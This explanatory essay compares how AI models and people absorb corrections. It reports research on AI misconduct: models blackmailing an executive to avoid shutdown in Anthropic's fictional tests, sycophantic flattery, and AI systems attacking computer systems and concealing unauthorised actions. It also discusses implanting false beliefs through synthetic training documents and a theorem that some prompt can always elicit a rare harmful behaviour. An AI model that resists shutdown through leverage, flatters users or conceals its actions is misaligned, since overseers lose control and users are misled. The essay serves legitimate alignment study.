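A more lasting approach is to train the model on many different documents that treat the new fact as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They had a language model write 40,000 documents about each claim, including news articles and textbook passages, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result.

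The model used the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually defended such claims through four rounds of argument with another model. Direct editing produced less consistent behaviour. The main exceptions to the trained model's consistency were claims that conflict with basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

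Corrections to facts can therefore carry over to their consequences, but Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each correction. True corrections may need fewer documents, since they fit better with the rest of what the model has learned. A preference label contains much less information than those documents and usually doesn't show what else would have to be true.

### Judging harm is different from judging truth

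To reduce harmful content, developers apply the same kind of feedback training to requests for things that models shouldn't provide, including attempts to trick the models. They also need to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model could otherwise avoid writing anything harmful by refusing everything, just as it could avoid stating falsehoods by always abstaining.

Some harmful statements are false, such as bad medical advice, and a rater can check those against evidence. Others are true, such as the correct maximum dose of a painkiller. A nurse and a person in crisis could both ask for that number, and the answer could help the nurse but endanger the person in crisis. The rater has to guess who is likely to be asking and decide, without an answer key, how much risk is acceptable.

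Raters can also disagree because their values differ. If six in ten find a joke about religion acceptable, the other four haven't necessarily made a mistake that more labels or an expert could correct. But training handles this disagreement the same way as one caused by a mistake. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to tell the joke or decline. With a weight of 0.2 on the drift penalty, a 60% preference among raters for telling the joke would make the model tell it 88% of the time. It would decline only 12% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred that it decline.

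Written principles can make these judgements more consistent. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, describes how the model should act and why. But people still have to choose the principles, and the principles won't settle every case.

### Examples of good conduct, and the reasons for it

The most detailed public evidence on how far such training carries over comes from tests of models acting on their own. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reading a company's email learned that an executive was about to shut the agent down and was having an affair. Claude 4 models, among others, sometimes blackmailed the executive.

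Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it had consisted of ordinary conversations, where the model had no tools and took no actions, and what the model learned there didn't carry over well enough to situations where it could send emails by itself. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the training was partly tied to one character.

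The team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas very similar to the test ones, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They also tried training on responses that discussed the ethics of the choice, and on a quite different set of conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved in three test scenarios.

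| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples that showed only the right action helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more. Conversations in which the model only gave advice, and never faced a dilemma of its own, worked as well as the best examples that resembled the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

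The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude had rewritten each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and when the team left out that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. Choosing among the near-copies by their scores from the reward model used for RLHF at the time worked even worse than keeping the ones that showed good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being bad at identifying good behaviour in these situations.

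They then ran an automated audit for a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on advice improved the overall result, but training on near-copies of the dilemmas didn't. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on near-copies, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on them. Training on near-copies also makes the test less useful, because a good score no longer indicates how the model behaves elsewhere.

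In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents taught the constitution's content better than conversations with the same information did. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that question-and-answer examples can teach a model to make things up when asked about a topic, which is close to Schulman's explanation of bluffing. Adding descriptions of irrelevant tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped somewhat, apparently because it made the training more varied.

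These results are encouraging, but they don't show that human feedback generalises this well, because Claude wrote and revised the advice and most of the experiments trained on examples instead of rewards. They also don't show whether the method would reduce factual errors, because the tests measured blackmail, sabotage and similar conduct. Learning why blackmail is wrong could plausibly help a model in many situations it has never seen. No comparable principle would let it work out a stranger's birthday, although it could learn reasons to admit that it doesn't know.

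How widely a correction generalises also depends on what the model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour and then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed, so the examples alone evidently did not determine which general rule a model learned.

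Anthropic's researchers don't regard the problem as solved. The top concern listed in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published seven months after the work on advice, is no longer limited to what models write.

Lindsey writes in an update that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

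This is consistent with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose near-copies are an example of poor generalisation. They found a kind of training that, on older models, carried over to the tests they chose. Lindsey's judgement covers a much wider range of training and behaviour. Together they suggest that good generalisation is possible but developers can't yet count on it.

### Can some prompt always bring a behaviour back?

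Even training that generalises well may only make a bad behaviour rare. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can still trigger a behaviour that is rare but not eliminated.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well:

P = α · P_bad + (1 − α) · P_good

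P is the probability that the model gives to a text, and α is the weight of the bad part before the model has read anything. Reading a prompt changes the weights. If a text is more typical of the bad part than of the good one, the odds that the continuation will come from the bad part go up:

new odds = α/(1 − α) · P_bad(prompt)/P_good(prompt)

However small α is, a large enough ratio outweighs it. Let D measure how strongly a typical sentence from the bad part distinguishes it from the good part. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists with a length, in sentences, of about

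(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / D

where ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of the bad part, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Because of the logarithm, the guaranteed length grows slowly as the behaviour becomes rarer. Suppose D is 5 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives 3.5 sentences if α is one in a million, and 4.9 if further training reduces α to one in a billion. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore adds only about 1.4 sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds the same amount.

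Training may also affect D. In experiments with Llama 2, Wolf and colleagues estimated that D was about five times as large after RLHF. If so, a behaviour could become rarer but easier to bring out. For a behaviour with α at one in a hundred and D at 1, the formula gives 8.3 sentences, more than twice as many as for the rarer behaviour above. They present the rise in D only as a conjecture, because nobody can extract the bad part of a real model and they had to substitute a separately trained one. The tested model shifted towards the bad behaviour within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts.

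The assumption that α is above zero seems reasonable, because RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its reward, and an exponential is never zero. The assumption about the bad part is much stronger. Any model can be written as a mixture, but the theorem requires a part that keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt and always remains distinguishable from the rest. This could describe a consistent character, such as a persistent conspiracy theorist, but it doesn't fit a model that occasionally gets a date wrong very well, because one wrong date needn't belong to a lasting pattern of error. The theorem therefore applies better to harmful conduct than to most hallucinations.

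It also assumes that every sentence has a fixed, correct behaviour score. This simplifies the mathematics, but people disagree about which sentences are harmful, and a sentence that is fine in one conversation may be harmful in another. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not how often ordinary users would write one. A model could behave well in nearly all normal conversations and still be vulnerable to someone who looks for its weak points. The good behavior matters more to a company worried about honest mistakes, while the vulnerability matters more to one worried about misuse.

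The proof concerns a model with fixed weights whose answers go straight to the user. Developers can limit prompt length, have a separate program check answers, or monitor the model's internal activity for signs of trouble. Each safeguard can miss things, but an attacker would have to get past it as well as the model's training.

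## Do AI systems shed errors faster than people do?

Developers can remove an error for every user at once by replacing the model with a version that doesn't make it, whereas people have to unlearn a misconception one by one. But a person can learn from a single correction and remember it the next day, which a deployed model usually can't. So the answer depends on whether "faster" means fewer examples, less time, more people helped or a correction that lasts.

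| | A person | A model during a conversation | A new version of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | Often one | One, if it contains good evidence | Usually thousands |
| Time | Minutes | Seconds | A day to restore an old version, often over a year to remove a known flaw |
| Who benefits | That person | That user | Every user |
| How long it lasts | Beyond the conversation, though the old claim may keep some influence | Until the conversation ends | Until a later version changes the behaviour |

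### How people respond to corrections

Psychologists often study corrections with a made-up news story. Participants might read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and later that this was wrong. When asked what could have caused explosions during the fire, they still tend to mention the liquids, even though they remember the story well. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, people usually rely on a false claim less after a correction, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

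In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested why this effect happens. They had 435 people read about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. One source in the story blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste. Another later said there was no evidence for this and that the company had complied with all standards. Each source was either a journalist with a good record or a blogger with a poor one.

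The retraction lowered agreement with the accusation on all nine questions asked both before and after it. About 45 minutes later, participants rated statements such as "The riverside pharmaceutical company should take responsibility for the incident". Those who had learned about each source before reading its statement agreed less if the retraction came from a credible source, and more if the accusation did. Those who learned about the sources afterwards took no account of credibility, although they had the information long before they rated the statements.

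Hey and colleagues conclude that people build a mental picture of events as they read and then revise it incompletely. Simply forgetting the retraction wouldn't explain why the timing mattered. Everyone in the main experiment read the accusation, so the results can't show how much it still influenced them compared with people who had never read it.

The effect also isn't universal. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports three experiments on whether a retracted accusation still damages someone's reputation. One found a small lasting effect and the other two found none. The wording of a correction also matters. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026), people relied less on a retracted claim when they were explicitly reminded of it.

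This evidence is easy to misread, as a dispute over a meta-analysis shows. In 2023, Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies of misinformation about science and concluded that attempts to debunk it failed on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that this result came from pooling two different measures: how far a correction lowered belief, and how far belief remained above its original level, which was counted as a negative effect.

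Suppose 20% of people believe a claim before a hoax spreads, 60% afterwards, and 40% after a correction. The correction has undone half the damage, but the two measures average zero, because belief is 20 points higher than before the hoax and 20 points lower than before the correction.

Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the pooled figure as a measure of whether corrections eliminate a false belief, and said they had never suggested that corrections have no effect. Measured separately, the effect of a correction was a drop in belief of 0.39 standard deviations (d = 0.39). If beliefs follow a normal distribution, about 65% of people who got no correction believed the claim more strongly than the average person who got one. The true effect may be smaller, because the pattern of results suggests that some studies of ineffective corrections were never published.

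The separate figure is more useful for comparing people with AI. It suggests that one correction about science typically weakens a false belief but leaves much of it in place.

### Confident errors

People are more likely to correct an error after feedback if they were confident in the wrong answer, which is known as the hypercorrection effect. The usual explanation is that they are surprised to be wrong, so they pay more attention to the feedback.

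In an experiment described in *Memory and truth* (2019), 24 people answered questions, rated their confidence and saw feedback on their errors. They were more likely to fix the errors they had been more confident about. When a person had made two errors with different confidence and later fixed only one, it was the more confident error in about 63% of cases. This corresponds to an average gamma correlation of 0.26, where 0 would mean that people fixed the more confident error half of the time.

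When the feedback was false, gamma was 0.40. People who had been confidently wrong readily replaced one error with another. The difference between 0.26 and 0.40 could be due to chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that hypercorrection depends on the new answer being true. People who learn from feedback can therefore adopt its errors, just as a model trained on raters' labels can.

Some forms of AI training also correct confident errors more strongly, while others hardly correct them at all. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability p. When it learns by copying that answer, each training step raises the answer's internal score by an amount proportional to

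1 − p

The push is 0.99 at p = 1% but only 0.50 at p = 50%, so a confident error gets the larger correction.

Trial-and-error training can reward a right answer only after the model produces it. If the model has a 1% chance of being right on each attempt, a group of eight attempts contains at least one right answer only 8% of the time, compared with more than 99% of the time if the chance is 50%. Trial and error therefore corrects a model's most confident errors most slowly, unless a developer also supplies the answer.

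### Fifty published findings, retested

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) provides evidence on how quickly flaws disappear from new models. The two Stanford researchers repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained on 30 September 2026.

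| Result | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired: a fifth of the original effect or less | 22 (44%) | Inventing references, miscounting letters, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing names of software packages, hallucinating in specialist subjects, obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
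| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praising what the user likes, AI judges favouring their own answers, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

The Russian magazine TechInsider reported that the AI flaws that were eliminated took about 16 months on average to disappear (Губайловский, 2026, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"). The times ranged from six weeks, for reasoning too long about simple arithmetic, to more than three years.

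According to a chart caption in the same report, about 60% of flaws were still noticeable two years after publication. This is compatible with the 16-month average, which leaves out flaws that still exist, however old they are. If 20 of the 50 flaws had expired within two years and two more had expired later, 60% would still have been visible after two years and 56% at the end, and the 22 that expired could still have lasted 16 months on average. The report credits the chart to Claude Opus 5.5, so the 60% deserves less weight than Queen and Zou's own counts.

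Queen and Zou also write that most of the findings had expired or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. Fewer than half of the findings expired at all, so this majority includes some that only weakened.

The pattern mostly fits the theory of why falsehoods arise. Models can avoid miscounting letters by using a better method, and that error has nearly disappeared. Hallucinations in specialist subjects, which depend more on rare facts, have become less common but persist.

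Invented references have declined the most. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews didn't exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, those two rarely invented any, although some other models still did. In a post about the study on the blog Paired Ends, Turner (2026) puts the rate for the best models at or near zero. But HalluHard showed that a real reference doesn't always support the claim it is cited for.

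The results on sycophancy are more mixed than the Russian headline suggests. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception expired, including the tendency to give up a correct answer when challenged. Only the tendency to adjust praise to what the user likes grew. A newer model may therefore defend facts better than its predecessors did but judge a user's poetry less reliably.

Other tests support only part of this improvement. Parikh (2026) ran the same short tests on four years of releases in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*. Whether a model held its position under pressure depended on its generation, and how it did so depended on the company that built it. But the University of Arizona announced in September 2026 that seven models had given way to misinformed arguments. One-off questions might not reveal this weakness, because a model that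 withstands one challenge may still yield to a long argument.

The 50 findings aren't a random sample of errors. Striking results are more likely to become widely cited, and developers know about widely cited flaws and can train against them directly. Obscure errors could easily last longer. The study also doesn't show what removed each flaw.

### Replacing a model is different from teaching it

Queen and Zou compared different models, which is like comparing this year's school leavers with those of 2023. If fewer of this year's group believe a myth, the teaching may have improved, but no individual has necessarily changed their mind. The human counterpart of a new model version is therefore a revised textbook. The continued influence experiments are a better comparison for correcting a single model.

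A new version reaches far more people than a textbook does, and much sooner. But everybody who asks before its release still gets the old answer. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 million questions a day and gives the same false claim in answer to one in a million. In 16 months, nearly 49,000 people will receive it. The new version then stops the falsehood for everybody at once. But people who already believe it still need a correction, and corrections work only moderately well.

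Falsehoods can also outlast the models that produced them when they end up in documents. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references invented by AI. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. Better models will add fewer, but somebody still has to find and remove the existing ones.

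Models can also repeat errors that people have already retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots had to find the retracted papers in a list of 132 publications. The chatbots were unreliable and gave different answers to the same prompt. This resembles continued influence, but the cause is probably different. People in the warehouse experiment had read the retraction, whereas a model's training text may contain a retracted paper many times and its retraction rarely or never.

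A developer can also undo an improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced users' delusions less, though it still did both to a substantial degree. When the researchers tested one model twice through the same programming interface, two months apart, its behaviour had completely reversed. Whatever the reason, users had no way of knowing that the earlier result no longer applied. People relapse too, but at different times, whereas a change to a model can affect all its users at once.

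### False claims within a conversation

During a conversation, a model's weights don't change, so any correction works through the text the model reads. In the simplest case, a user makes a false claim and then takes it back. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether models then return to the answer they would have given if the user had never made the claim.

In one example, a model was asked whether toads are frogs and correctly chose the answer that they technically are. The user then insisted, more and more strongly, that they are different species, and the model switched its answer. When the user told it to ignore the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge, it repeated the wrong answer.

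Shnaidman used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks and seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The main measure was

remaining influence = p_after(wrong answer) − p_clean(wrong answer)

where p_clean is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer in a fresh conversation, and p_after the probability after the pressure and the attempted repair. Subtracting p_clean matters because a model may have found the wrong answer plausible all along.

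Results varied a great deal. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9% at first, 92% under pressure and still 75% after being asked to ignore the pressure. On TruthfulQA, the probability Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer rose from 10% to 93% under pressure, then fell to 11% after the same request.

The table shows how many of the 14 model-benchmark combinations recovered after each kind of repair. Shnaidman counted a recovery only if the remaining influence was at most 2.5 percentage points, accuracy was no more than one point below its original level, and three similar conditions were met. Some of the failures were therefore small.

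| Repair | Recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| User admits that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| System instruction warns about the pressure | 2 |
| Model has to check its own answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| Factual restatement of the task replaces the conversation | 12 |
| Deletion of all the messages containing pressure | 14 |

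Full deletion worked, as expected, because the model then receives almost the same text as in a fresh conversation. Partial deletion didn't work well. In five combinations with a strong effect, the average remaining influence was 46 percentage points with the whole conversation in place and 28 points when only the mildest pressure was left. The influence disappeared only when the last message applying pressure was also deleted.

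A neutral conversation of similar length had almost no effect, so length alone didn't cause the problem. Merely mentioning the wrong answer had a smaller effect than having a user argue for it. But the conversations also contained the model's own wrong answers, so some of the influence may come from a tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of user pressure.

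Adding trusted evidence worked nearly as well as deletion. With the whole conversation still in place, accuracy was 37% when the model was just asked to ignore the pressure and 93% when it was given a block of trusted evidence. However, Shnaidman built this evidence from the benchmarks' own correct answers. The result shows that the models can use a reliable correction when they get one, but a real system would first have to find the correction and know that it was reliable.

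This is similar to the results in people. Hey and colleagues cite studies in which a retraction worked better when it came with another explanation of what had happened, though the retracted claim often kept some influence. A bare "that was wrong" leaves people, and apparently models, with nothing to replace the false claim. The practical difference is that a user can open a new chat, but nobody can delete part of a person's memory. The models in the experiment were small and older than today's best, which may well recover better. Queen and Zou found that models no longer abandon correct answers when challenged, which suggests such an improvement, but they didn't test recovery after a model had already yielded.

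### Lasting memory and continual learning

A new chat removes true corrections along with false claims. If a user explains that a formula is wrong, the model will usually make the same mistake in the next conversation. Companies have tried to solve this by adding memory, which typically stores notes about the user as text and puts them into later prompts without changing the model's weights.

Memory can preserve a user's misconception as easily as a true correction, and it can also encourage sycophancy. Researchers at MIT and Penn State tested how information from earlier conversations affects models' behavior. According to Penn State, agreeableness rose most when the model had a short profile of the user in its memory. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* adds that the newest models increasingly include such profiles. Even random text from invented conversations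 made some models more likely to agree, so the length of the history may matter as well as its content.

Models were also more likely to mirror a user's political views if the conversation revealed something about them. Users said the models had identified those views correctly about half the time, so a model could adapt its answers to opinions the user doesn't hold.

Assistants that run for days can develop a related problem. Research described by AIhub found that models' stated beliefs drift as they take in new material, and that memory makes the drift larger. People's beliefs also change with experience, but users may not notice the change in an assistant, and may trust it more the longer they use it.

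Continual learning would go further by updating a model's weights as it gains experience. The main technical obstacle is that learning new facts can make a model lose old ones. Self-distillation greatly reduced this loss in Kaplan and colleagues' 2026 experiments, but even small losses add up. If each round of updating erased 2% of a model's other facts, it would lose about 18% of them in ten rounds. Developers could limit this by also retraining on old facts, at extra cost.

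Even with a method that avoided these losses, developers would have to choose whom a user's correction should reach. If it changes the weights that all users share, everyone benefits, but everyone is also exposed to any falsehood that a mistaken or malicious user teaches the model. Changing only a private copy limits both the harm and the benefit to whoever uses that copy. People face a similar problem and rely on teachers, editors and experts to decide which corrections to pass on. For a model, the developer has to decide, either by hand or with software that makes its own mistakes.

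### Do people generalise better?

Sutskever argued in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. He was puzzled that they did so well on benchmarks yet failed so often in practical use, and suspected that reinforcement learning or the choice of training data might be responsible. If he is right about generalisation, a model needs many more corrections than a person does to stop making the same kind of error.

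The amount of text involved seems to support him. People become competent with a tiny fraction of the text a model reads in pretraining, though they also learn from seeing, touching and doing things, and evolution gave them a head start.

If pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood combined, a fairer comparison starts after pretraining. In Anthropic's tests, training on about 3 million tokens of conversations about users' ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated misbehaviour. At the reading speed LeCun assumed, a person reading eight hours a day would read that much in about 19 days. But this was probably a favourable case, since alignment training often generalises poorly.

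The psychological evidence also shows that people often fail to carry a correction through to its consequences. In continued influence experiments, participants may remember that a company didn't dump waste and still think it should take responsibility. Models that have had a fact edited often fail in much the same way.

None of these experiments gave people and models the same correction and the same follow-up questions, so the size of the difference remains uncertain. It wouldn't be hard to measure, because psychologists compare people who read a retraction with people who never read the false claim, and Shnaidman compared models in the same way. Researchers could use the waterworks story to test both people and models.
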